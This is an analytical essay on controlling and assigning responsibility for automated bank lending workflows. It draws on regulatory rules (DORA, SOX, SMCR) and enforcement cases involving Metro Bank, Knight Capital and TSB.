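The obvious way to test the loan workflow is to run cases with known answers, such as applicants just above and just below each cut-off. The FDA also accepts unscripted testing, in which testers choose what to try as they go. One form is error guessing, where they draw on past failures. A tester at the bank might submit a payslip with a bonus on it, send the same application twice, or freeze the lending system just after the bot has saved a record. The FDA expects more evidence when the risk is higher.

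All of this has to happen in a test copy of the lending system. Cascais Brás and colleagues report in the journal *Information* that some of the practitioners they interviewed linked unauthorised transactions to people choosing the wrong environment, for example running something on the live system by mistake. The study drew on 155 sources and 31 interviews, and 30 of the interviewees opposed giving everyone on a project the same permissions.

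The interviews are weaker evidence than the literature review. About two thirds of the interviewees were developers, nine had no RPA processes of their own, and some questions were hard to disagree with. Everyone agreed, for instance, that preparing employees is important for reducing compliance risks. The study is a useful account of what practitioners believe, but the researchers did not count bot failures or compare firms with strong and weak controls.

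Someone other than the builder should approve an automation, for the same reason that a bank separates entering a payment from releasing it. Eulerich and colleagues would also deny the people who develop and test a bot the access needed to move it into live use. On a low-code platform, firms have to set up this separation deliberately. If the analyst can edit the live workflow, pressing "save" releases the change, and any earlier approval doesn't cover the version now in use.

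American listed companies have another reason to control changes. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, their managers must assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor also gives an opinion on it. The assessment includes IT general controls, which govern access to systems, the development of new software, changes to existing software and daily operations. The loan bot is relevant because the loans it enters become assets on the bank's balance sheet. The consultancy Protiviti advises firms to flag such bots when they first consider building them, because external auditors will examine them more closely.

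Good change control also makes the audit cheaper. An automated control that nobody has altered should work the same way every time. The standard for these audits, AS 2201 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), therefore lets an auditor test such a control thoroughly once, then confirm in later years that it has not changed and that the general controls still work, instead of repeating the test. This suits the cut-off rule in step 4, but not the payslip reader if the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor could change the model without leaving any trace in the bank's change log.

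### When AI writes the workflow

Builders increasingly ask an AI agent to write the script or workflow. The agent can produce changes faster than anyone can review them, so a firm has to choose which ones to review carefully.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of oversight for regulated firms. Software assigns each task to a level according to its regulatory impact, how close it is to customers, whether the firm can reverse it and how sensitive the data are.

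| Level | Example | What a person does | Evidence specific to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing a credit approval threshold | Approves the plan before the agent writes code, then approves the release | Reviewer's reasons, edits and signed authorisation |
| 2 | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app | Approves the release | Reviewer's identity and signed authorisation |
| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Responds if monitoring finds a problem | Automatic release record and monitoring results |

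At every level the firm also keeps the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, and the results of tests and security scans.

The idea is sensible, but the published rules have a gap. Kang wants uncertain cases to go to the strictest level, yet the classifier sends anything that directly affects customers to level 2 before it tests for uncertainty. A credit change mislabelled as an ordinary customer-facing change would therefore never reach the uncertainty test. Putting that test first would fix this.

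Kang would also let a type of task move to a lighter level after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if monitoring finds no anomalies, reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance staff agree. Twenty releases is a small sample. If one release in ten were faulty, the chance of 20 clean ones in a row would still be about 12% (0.9²⁰), and at one in twenty, about 36%. Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding, but the estimate comes from a model, not from a firm that has tried the scheme.

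*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real use of a platform built by Zafin, a Toronto company that makes software for banks. The study covered 49 requests for new features at Zafin, and all the researchers work there. The platform can pause for a person when a request arrives, when the agent has a plan and when the work is finished. It also keeps the plan, a transcript of each step, test results and screenshots.

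People intervened 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of 2, so a few requests needed much more help than the rest. Staff estimated that the platform saved 53% of the effort overall, with savings of 38% on a complex pricing system and 76% on a simpler application that consists mostly of screens. Team leaders checked the estimates, but nobody did the same work without the platform for comparison.

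An intervention in this study could be a correction or just a clarification, and the researchers did not measure code quality. The figure of 2.9 therefore shows that people were still involved, but not how many faults they caught or missed.

### Breakdowns that nobody caused by editing

Even stable systems change occasionally, so a workflow can pass every test and then fail months later, although its own script has not changed. One RPA manager told Cascais Brás and colleagues that a process whose screens or rules change every month is a poor candidate for a bot.

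| What changes | Possible effect on the loan workflow | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An update rearranges the lending system's screen | The bot types the amount into the wrong field | Compare each saved record with the intended entry |
| The credit bureau sends a blank where it used to send a zero | The risk model treats unknown debts as no debts | Track the daily share of blanks and the average value |
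| The vendor updates the payslip reader | Incomes come out differently, with no error message | Run the same test payslips every day |
| A data feed drops some applications | Some applicants never hear back | Compare the number of cases in with the number out |

For the first of these, the bank should read the saved records from a database report if it can. If the bot rereads them from the same rearranged screen, it may look in the same wrong field, find what it typed there and miss the error.

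To monitor the payslip reader, the bank could keep 200 payslips that people have already read and run them through step 2 every morning. If the model is unchanged, nearly all of the readings should match the previous day's. If 12 readings differ one morning, that is a strong sign of an update, even if the vendor hasn't announced one. If 10 of the 12 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the new version is probably worse, because 10 or more of the 12 would change for the worse only about 2% of the time if the versions were equally good. The bank can also ask the vendor to keep it on a fixed version, though vendors usually withdraw old versions eventually.

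Reconciliation means comparing the number of cases that enter a process with the number that come out. On any day, the following should hold for the loan workflow:

applications received = approved + declined + waiting for a reviewer + failed + withdrawn.

If the form records 340 applications and the right-hand side is 210 + 75 + 49 + 3 + 1 = 338, two applications are missing. Matching reference numbers is better than comparing totals, which can miss errors that cancel out, such as one application entered twice and another not at all. Even a perfect match would not reveal the misread payslip, because that application still appears once on each side.

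### Metro Bank's missing transactions

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank describes what can happen without this check. In June 2016 the British bank introduced software to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. A separate database sent the software batches of customer, account and transaction records. The software rejected any transaction whose account it did not recognise.

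The fault was in the code that selected which account records to send. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record was timestamped one day after the processing day, but the code looked for a timestamp one day before it, so it skipped the record. The software still received the customer's transactions, but it rejected them for lack of a matching account until somebody updated the account record.

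Metro's staff found the error only in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to the main banking system. By the time the bank fixed it in July, more than 46 million transactions worth over £31 billion had gone unmonitored. Including other rejected data, over 60 million transactions, about 6% of the volume, went unmonitored between June 2016 and December 2020. After the fix, rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August.

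The software put every rejected account and transaction record in a folder that staff called "Bad Data", but nobody had the job of regularly reviewing them. Some junior employees noticed how many there were and raised it in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a committee that included senior managers agreed to a review, but the action was left out of the final minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". An internal report that April warned that the bank never fully compared the records at the source with those in the monitoring software, so a record could go missing without any error message. The rejected records also included internal transfers that did not need monitoring, which made it hard to see how serious the problem was.

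In December 2020 Metro began sending a daily record count with the data, and an email alerted staff if the records the software accepted and rejected did not add up to that count. The FCA believes that effective reconciliation from the start could have exposed the timestamp error sooner, but the check it describes might not have been enough. If the database sends 1,000 transactions and the software accepts 940 and rejects 60, the totals agree and no email goes out. A bank in this position also needs an alert based on the number of rejected records, and a count from the original banking system that includes records the database never sent.

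Correcting the failure took nearly three years because the monitoring software could not process transactions from past dates, so Metro had to run the monitoring rules separately over the missing accounts. A coding error left some customers out of this review, and a second round produced 4,946 further alerts. The two rounds led to 153 suspicious activity reports and 43 account closure notices. The FCA fined Metro £16.7 million, after a 30% discount for settling early.

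### Changing a live workflow

DORA requires EU financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their technology. Under its detailed rules, the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. The firm must also decide in advance how it will abandon a change that goes wrong. Urgent changes can go ahead under an emergency procedure, but the firm has to document and reassess them afterwards.

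At the loan bank, the analyst might ask to raise the lower cut-off in step 4 so that the workflow approves more loans automatically. This changes one number but could affect hundreds of applicants a month. A change to the form's font would need only a quick look, but here a sensible approver would ask for a rerun of last month's applications with the new cut-off, to see which decisions change and how those borrowers resemble past defaulters.

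The rules work less well for changes that others make. The bank can hardly approve in advance an update that the payslip reader's vendor installs overnight without notice. It can require notice in the contract. It can also treat a sudden change in the daily test results as a late change request, and send cases to reviewers until someone has tested the new version.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

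Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how a faulty release nearly destroyed it. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 27 July 2012, staff began installing new code on its eight servers in stages. The code reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation because no written procedure required it.

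Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, its developers moved the code that counted how many shares Knight had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously.

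The router sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and completed more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had bought some shares and sold others it did not own, which left it with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. It lost over $460 million getting out of them.

Managers saw positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the account's total passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring tool did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

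Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The SEC also criticised the firm's response to a mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send faulty orders.

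### What a stop control needs

People at Knight were watching and had the means to disconnect the router. If the loan bank has to stop its own workflow, it will need what they lacked.

**Automatic limits.** No person can react within a second, so the limit itself must block the action. It should also compare the automation's output with its input, because 212 orders cannot legitimately turn into millions. For the loan bot, a check outside the script could refuse any entry without a matching decision from step 4, and any second entry for the same application. It could also pause the bot when the day's approvals exceed a set number. If approvals average 200 a day and vary only by chance, they would exceed 245 on roughly one day in a thousand. Real demand varies more, for example after an advertising campaign, so the bank should set the number from its own history.

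The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For every hour the bot runs, including nights, the bank should name a person authorised to stop it before anyone knows the cause of a fault. At 10,000 applications a month, a two-hour halt delays about 28 applicants, while a fault that goes unnoticed for a twelve-hour night affects about 167. Staff will probably hesitate if they have to justify every false alarm to an annoyed manager, so the bank should make clear that it accepts some unnecessary halts.

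That person also has to know what each switch does.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Close the online form | New applications | Runs already under way and items in the queue |
| Pause the bot in the orchestrator | Further entries by that bot | Automatic decisions in steps 2 to 4 |
| Disable the bot's account in the lending system | New logins with that account | Earlier steps, and possibly a session that is already open |
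| Hold outgoing payments | Money leaving the bank | Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and letters |

In most emergencies the bank would hold payments first, since a payment is the hardest thing to undo, and then pause the bot. It should practise this in the test environment, partly to find out how long it takes.

The bank needs a plan for the applications that queue up while the workflow is stopped. About 330 arrive each day. At ten minutes each, processing them by hand would take about 55 hours a day, enough work for seven or eight people. If the bank has moved those people to other jobs, it can't go back to processing every application by hand. It might instead process only those with a deadline and tell other applicants to expect a delay. Before the workflow restarts, someone has to look for applications the bot left half finished and refresh any old credit data.

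To correct wrong results, the bank must first find the affected cases, which requires the exact time of the faulty release and the version that each run used. If the fault lasted 48 hours, about 670 applications would need checking, which would take roughly 44 hours at four minutes each. The bank can send wrongly declined applicants a new decision and an apology, and offer easier terms on unaffordable loans it has already paid out. Metro's second round of alerts is a reason to have someone independent check the correction as well.

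Going back to the previous version is often the quickest repair, but Knight shows that this change can also fail, because the older code may not work with settings the firm has altered since. The bank should therefore test the rollback before each release.

Halting an automation at an EU bank may also trigger reporting deadlines under DORA, which requires firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. An initial notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month after that. Apart from certain cyberattacks, an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. These include a duration of more than 24 hours, costs above €100,000 and effects on more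 than 10% of the clients who use the service. A two-day loan fault that produced a few hundred bad loans could cross the first two. The bank would still have to decide whether small loans are a critical service, which is much easier to do before an incident than during one.

### Retirement

None of the fourteen controls from Eulerich and colleagues deals with permanently switching off a bot, although leftover code caused the damage at Knight. The SEC faulted Knight for having no protocol for retesting unused code on its live servers. Knight could have avoided the need for retesting by deleting the code in 2003.

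To retire the loan workflow, the bank would switch off its trigger and schedule, let the remaining applications finish or move them elsewhere, and remove the script from every machine. It would then close the machine accounts and cancel the connections, since a thief could use a forgotten account that has permission to enter loans. Other workflows may depend on the loan workflow. For example, a monthly report that reads the bot's output may keep running and show zero new loans. The bank should keep the inventory entry, with the retirement date and the location of the archived script and logs, because a borrower may question a loan years after the bot that entered it is retired.

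## Who answers for an automated outcome

A borrower who questions an old loan may learn exactly what the retired bot did. The bank has to justify the outcome to the regulator and pay any compensation, and some of its employees may also have to answer for it under separate rules.

### The firm, the senior manager and the employee

The firm answers to customers and regulators. A loan applicant whom a bank wrongly declines deals only with the bank and does not have to work out which step failed. In Britain, the applicant can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Applicants can also claim compensation under data protection law if inaccurate data caused them damage. A regulator can fine the bank for weak controls even if no applicant complains.

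In some countries a senior manager also has a personal duty to the regulator. This duty concerns the manager's conduct, so a bad outcome does not by itself show a breach.

An employee answers to the employer, which can retrain, discipline or dismiss them. British banks have less freedom in this than most employers. Most of their staff must follow the regulators' conduct rules, which require due skill, care and diligence. A bank must tell the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking these rules, such as a loan officer who made a careless decision.

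A bank can be in the wrong even when none of its staff are. If the vendor of the payslip reader installs a bad update overnight, the bank still owes every affected applicant a correct decision. But the loan officers may have followed their instructions, and the senior manager may have arranged the daily tests that caught the problem the next morning.

### One wrongly declined loan

Suppose the payslip reader again returns 2,400 for an applicant who earns 4,200, but this time the risk score falls between the two cut-offs, so the application goes to a loan officer. The officer's screen shows the name, the amount and the score. The officer declines the loan, the applicant complains, and the bank finds the error.

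The analyst who built the workflow knew that everything after step 2 depended on one number, and chose what the officer would see on screen. Adding the payslip and the extracted income would have taken a few minutes. The analyst probably did not know how often the payslip reader makes mistakes, because nobody had compared its readings with those made by people.

The head of consumer lending, as process owner, could have ordered that comparison and planted errors to see how many the officers caught. The process owner's position is the hardest to defend because no one else in the story can change the form, the cut-offs, the screen and the time allowed per case.

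The loan officer could have learned the true income only by opening the payslip. If the payslip was one click away, the bank can fairly criticise the officer for not opening it. If the officer had to request it from another department and had four minutes for the case, the criticism should go to whoever set that time limit.

The IT department knew which version of the script was running and that the bot had entered the result correctly. Its staff had no reason to question an income of 2,400. They would bear more responsibility if the vendor had changed the reader and nobody had been running daily tests.

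The risk function could have insisted that the payslip reader get the same risk rating as the credit decision. An American bank might not have reviewed the reader at all, because the April 2026 model guidance excludes generative AI.

The vendor knew more than anyone about the document reader's weaknesses, such as misreading payslips that print basic salary next to full monthly pay. It may not have known that the bank would use the reader's output to decide loans without checking a second source.

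The senior manager responsible for retail lending could not have known about this applicant, and no regulator would expect them to. But they could have asked what share of errors the reviewers catch. If nobody in the bank could answer, that would have been a warning that the reviews might not be working.

Nobody in this chain had all the information. Asking who made the mistake doesn't help the bank much, because a language model made it. It is more useful to ask whose job it was to combine what each person knew, and the bank has to assign that job before anything goes wrong. It could use a table like this one.

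| Matter | Who does the work | Who answers for it | Senior manager above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs in step 4 | Credit analysts | Head of consumer lending | Head of retail banking |
| What reviewers see, and time per case | The workflow's builder | Head of consumer lending | Head of retail banking |
| Decision on a referred application | Loan officer | Loan officer, given that screen and that time | Head of retail banking |
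| Accuracy of the payslip reader | Operations staff who run the daily test | Head of consumer lending | Head of retail banking |
| Releases, bot accounts and stop controls | IT staff | Head of IT | Chief operating officer |
| Vendor contract and notice of changes | Procurement staff | Head of IT | Chief operating officer |
| Risk rating, and planted errors to test reviewers | Risk officers | Head of credit risk | Chief risk officer |

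Each row has one name in the third column because two people who share a task can each assume that the other is doing it. I expect firms are most likely to get the fourth row wrong. Many would give the payslip reader to IT because it is software, and then the person who answers for its accuracy would not see how an incorrect income figure affects a loan.

### Britain's "reasonable steps" test

Britain has the most developed rules on personal responsibility, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped penalties after the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

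Anyone who takes a senior management post needs the regulators' approval. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what they answer for. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the firm itself certifies that they are fit for the job.

A regulator that wants to hold a senior manager liable for the firm's breach has to show three things:

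- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

An earlier version of the law would have required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. A regulator can also act under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies.

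No senior management post covers AI specifically, so the senior manager who runs a business area answers for its automated decisions. At the loan bank, the head of retail banking answers for automated lending just as for manual lending. Reasonable steps would probably include knowing which decisions the workflow makes alone, getting regular figures on its errors, and acting on them. If a quarterly report showed that reviewers caught 30% of planted errors, a manager who asked for a better screen and checked the next quarter's figure would be in a good position even if it had barely moved. A manager who only filed the report, or who had never asked for such a figure, would not be.

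Mills (2026) reported that no firm wanted the accountability model changed. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) quotes his argument for keeping it. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth, but its managers cannot do so as easily when they are personally accountable. FCA rules reinforce this by forbidding firms to pay fines the FCA imposes on their staff.

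There is doubt about how the test applies when software does more by itself. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills found the regime robust while AI assists or advises people, but saw a problem in the growing opacity of more autonomous AI. The loan workflow fits this pattern poorly because it approves most loans without human review but is not opaque. Anyone can read its rule, and its risk model is an ordinary statistical one, so a manager could not claim that the system was too opaque to supervise.

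### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The clearest example of personal liability for technology comes from TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, and did not involve AI. TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it, TSB decided in December 2015 to move to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. SABIS, a group of Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, would design, build and run the new version with help from outside suppliers.

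TSB planned the main move for November 2017, but postponed it and carried it out over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some problems lasted for months.

In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, after a settlement discount. Four months later it fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 by a 30% settlement discount. His fine was the first enforcement action against a senior manager for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023).

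Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him accountable for TSB's information technology. He and another senior manager divided the outsourcing duties, and he answered for the bank's relationship with SABIS. The PRA's final notice to Abarca (2023) traces the breach to how he relied on one letter.

On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to confirmations that SABIS had received, or still expected, from its own critical suppliers. The PRA concluded that these were partly statements of good intention about the future, and several came with caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He told the board in one paragraph that it could rely on the letter, which the board never saw.

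TSB had also moved a few services to the new platform early, and each move ran into difficulties. Abarca did not ensure that TSB then formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

The PRA fined Abarca for what he did with the assurance he received, which fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post, and not for the platform's failure itself. It identified configuration, capacity and coding as the direct causes of that failure, and accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the move when the bank was not ready.

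The lesson also applies to the loan bank. If the vendor claims its payslip reader is 98% accurate, a senior manager should want to know which payslips it was tested on and whether the bank's own test of 200 payslips gives a similar figure. After a bad update, the manager should have someone reassess the vendor as well as the update. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws a similar lesson from older enforcement cases on IT. It expects boards and senior managers to examine why the firm wants an AI tool, what the tool depends on, how staff tested and approved it, and how it performs in use.

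I would be careful about drawing more than that from the case, because it is a single settled decision and the project threatened the whole bank. A regulator might be less interested in one lending workflow, however badly its owner ran it.

### The FCA's publication of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, with 20 short case studies covering consumer outcomes, governance and operational resilience. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026), the publication applies to tools that a firm builds or buys, AI inside another system, and tools that only support staff decisions. The loan workflow would be covered however the bank described it.

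The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to answer for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that they do not have to be technical experts but must understand enough to challenge the AI. Compliance, risk and audit staff also need enough expertise to challenge it, and the authority to intervene.

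The FCA is wary of relying on human review. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) describes its warning that manual checks can give firms false comfort while the underlying problem remains. Oversight can also become a box-ticking exercise. If people repeatedly have to step in, the firm should consider whether the model or its use needs to change. At the loan bank, a steady 84 corrections a month would be a reason to examine the payslip reader, as well as evidence that the reviewers are useful.

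Some firms deployed AI before arranging its governance. According to the National Law Review, this left gaps in accountability, and staff had no clear way to raise risks as they emerged or to challenge decisions. Metro Bank's junior staff were in a similar position when they noticed the folder of rejected transactions. One firm in the FCA's examples instead set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

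The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. A central register helps with accountability only if each entry includes a person's name. A bank that registers only agents would also leave out the loan workflow, which contains no agents.

### Did the Treasury Committee get its answer?

In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, asked the FCA to issue comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover, among other things, the level of assurance expected of senior managers when AI causes harm.

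Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its framework applies to AI, and to the review that Mills was then carrying out. Mills later recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. The October publication was the FCA's response to the Committee and arrived before the deadline.

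I think the FCA met the request only in part. The examples are illustrative and create no requirements, and the FCA did not set a level of assurance. The head of retail banking still cannot tell from the examples whether testing 50 planted errors a year is enough, or whether a 30% catch rate is acceptable.

There is a decent argument for leaving the standard at "reasonable". A number would suit some firms badly and would soon become a target, and what is reasonable depends on the size of the firm and the harm at stake. The drawback is that firms will learn the details from enforcement cases, after the events, and there are few so far.

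### The United States and Hong Kong

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each American brokerage firm to have a system for supervising its staff that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Final responsibility for supervision rests with the firm, which must write down its procedures and appoint a qualified supervisor, called a principal, for each type of business. FINRA applies the rule whatever technology a firm uses. In a 2024 notice on generative AI, FINRA told firms that use AI as part of their supervision to cover the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures.

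American brokerage firms name individual supervisors, but the firm chooses them and the duty to supervise starts with the firm. A chief compliance officer usually advises the business, and FINRA said in 2022 that it charges compliance officers under its supervision rule only if the firm gave them supervisory duties and they failed to carry those out reasonably. The SEC brought its case over Knight Capital's faulty software release against the company alone.

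American banking agencies can also penalize individuals, sometimes much more heavily than the PRA did. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed in 2020 to pay the OCC $17.5 million over the bank's sales practices and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. But American agencies have to establish after the event who was responsible, whereas in Britain the PRA could start from a document in which TSB had already set out Abarca's responsibilities.

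Hong Kong's approach is closer to Britain's. Since 2017 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has required brokers and asset managers to name a "manager in charge" for each of eight core functions, including each key business line, risk management, compliance and information technology. Firms submit the names with a chart of reporting lines. The scheme created no new offence, since the SFC could already discipline people involved in running a licensed firm, but named managers can no longer claim that the function was somebody else's responsibility.

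A Hong Kong broker that ran something like the payslip reader would have to decide whether the business line manager or the technology manager was responsible for it. A regulator could reasonably question both managers, so they would do well to agree in writing on who is responsible.

### Vendors and contracts

In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. For those highly material systems, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500. The figure does not show how many of these firms also ran their own tests, but any that did not are relying on the kind of evidence that got Abarca into trouble.

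Regulators hold the firm responsible because only the firm has the licence and the customers. If a bank could pass the duty to a supplier, it could escape supervision by outsourcing whatever it found hardest to control. The PRA applied its outsourcing rules to TSB even though its supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same group. Under the EU's DORA regulation, financial firms remain fully responsible for compliance when they buy technology services. Under the FCA's guidance on agentic AI, firms are also responsible for both the tools they build and those they get from suppliers, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

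A vendor can acquire legal duties without relieving the bank of any, which gives an applicant a second party to pursue. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders follow closely. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim that Workday, a recruitment software vendor, had acted as the employers' agent and could be liable for discrimination.

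A bank's contract with its vendor can include an indemnity under which the vendor covers certain losses. It can also entitle the bank to notice before a model changes, test results, and access for auditors. And it can preserve the bank's options, for example by keeping a fixed version of the model available for some months or requiring the vendor to help the bank move to another supplier. The FCA's October examples encourage firms to strengthen their rights to notice of changes, and include a firm that had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired.

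The indemnity is usually the weakest of these, because vendors cap their liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the payslip reader costs 5p a page and the bank handles 10,000 applications a month, for an annual fee of £6,000. If a bad update made 5% of readings wrong for a month, and half of those changed the decision, the bank would make 250 wrong decisions. At £400 each, they would cost £100,000 if reviewers corrected none of them, and the bank could recover at most 6% of that under the cap. A week's notice of the update would be worth far more than the indemnity, because the bank could use it to run its 200 test payslips.

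Small buyers may not get even that. A lender paying £6,000 a year has little influence over a large technology company, which will offer its standard terms. The lender can still run the daily test, which needs nobody's consent, and keep a second reader ready.

Britain has a separate regime for the largest suppliers, which lets regulators oversee "critical third parties" directly. The Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and the Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions during the year. Designation would give regulators information about suppliers that no single bank can get, but the banks would keep their own duties.

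### A person at every decision, or one person for the process

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider human approval of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

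Several lawmakers and at least one financial regulator call for a person to decide or check certain outcomes. California and Arizona require a clinician to decide each refusal of care on medical grounds. In a November 2024 circular on generative AI, Hong Kong's SFC treats using a language model to give clients investment advice, recommendations or research as high-risk, and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it.

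The case for the process rests partly on the experiments, in which reviewers missed many bad items, and missed the most where these were rarest. It also rests on who can fix the cause of an error. Suppose misread payslips cause 100 of the loan bank's 200 wrong decisions a month, and the head of consumer lending changes the form so that applicants can see and correct the income the software has read. If applicants correct 60 of the 100 errors, and reviewers would have caught about 25 of those 60 anyway, the net gain is about 35 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 applications instead of 1,500 would correct 36 more errors than the present policy, but take another 567 hours. Changing the form would be cheaper, but loan officers don't have the authority to do it.

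(The real gain might be smaller, since an applicant whose income came out too high has a reason to keep quiet. The correction would mostly help people the bank was about to decline wrongly.)

Those who want a person involved in each decision have good reason, because someone responsible for a whole process answers for its average results. A head of lending can meet every target while the firm makes 116 wrong decisions a month, without anyone having considered the affected applicants' cases. A person can also learn things that are not in the data, as the Chinese loan officers did when they spoke to applicants. And a senior manager is held accountable after the event, too late to help a patient who needed the treatment in March.

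The disagreement depends mostly on whether the reviewer has something to add. A physician who reads a patient's record knows things that the insurer's software may not, and a wrong refusal may be impossible to repair, so the American rules seem right for those cases. A loan officer looking at the same score and three fields as the software adds very little. For small loans I find the officials' position more convincing, provided that applicants can get a person to reconsider on request and that somebody measures the errors, because without that measurement responsibility for the whole process is only nominal.

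The two sides are also closer than they sound. A firm can make one manager answer for the process and still have checkpoints, and the manager may well decide that some decisions need them. The officials do not accept the reviewer as a firm's complete answer to who is accountable.

### The moral crumple zone

Putting a reviewer at every decision also makes that reviewer the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can settle on a person who had little control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

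One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control panel light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving pilots who rarely flew manually at that altitude to deal with a confusing situation.

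The loan officer's position is similar, though less dramatic. The bank assumes in its policy that reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. An officer who handles 300 of the 1,500 monthly cases will see about 28 errors and miss about 11. The bank accepted that rate when it chose the screen and the four minutes. If it disciplines the officer because one of the 11 leads to a complaint, it is punishing a result it had planned for.

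Elish's idea can be used to excuse too much. Doctors who signed batches of denials in 1.2 seconds each had some control, since they could have opened a file or refused to sign. A sensible test is to compare what the reviewer did with what a careful colleague would have done on the same screen in the same time. If the colleague would probably have missed the error too, the process is at fault.

Senior managers can also end up in the crumple zone, since a firm may blame the manager who answers for an AI agent that nobody can explain. The "reasonable steps" test gives managers some protection, because it requires only what someone in their post could have done. That protection is weaker while they have to guess what the regulator will count as reasonable.

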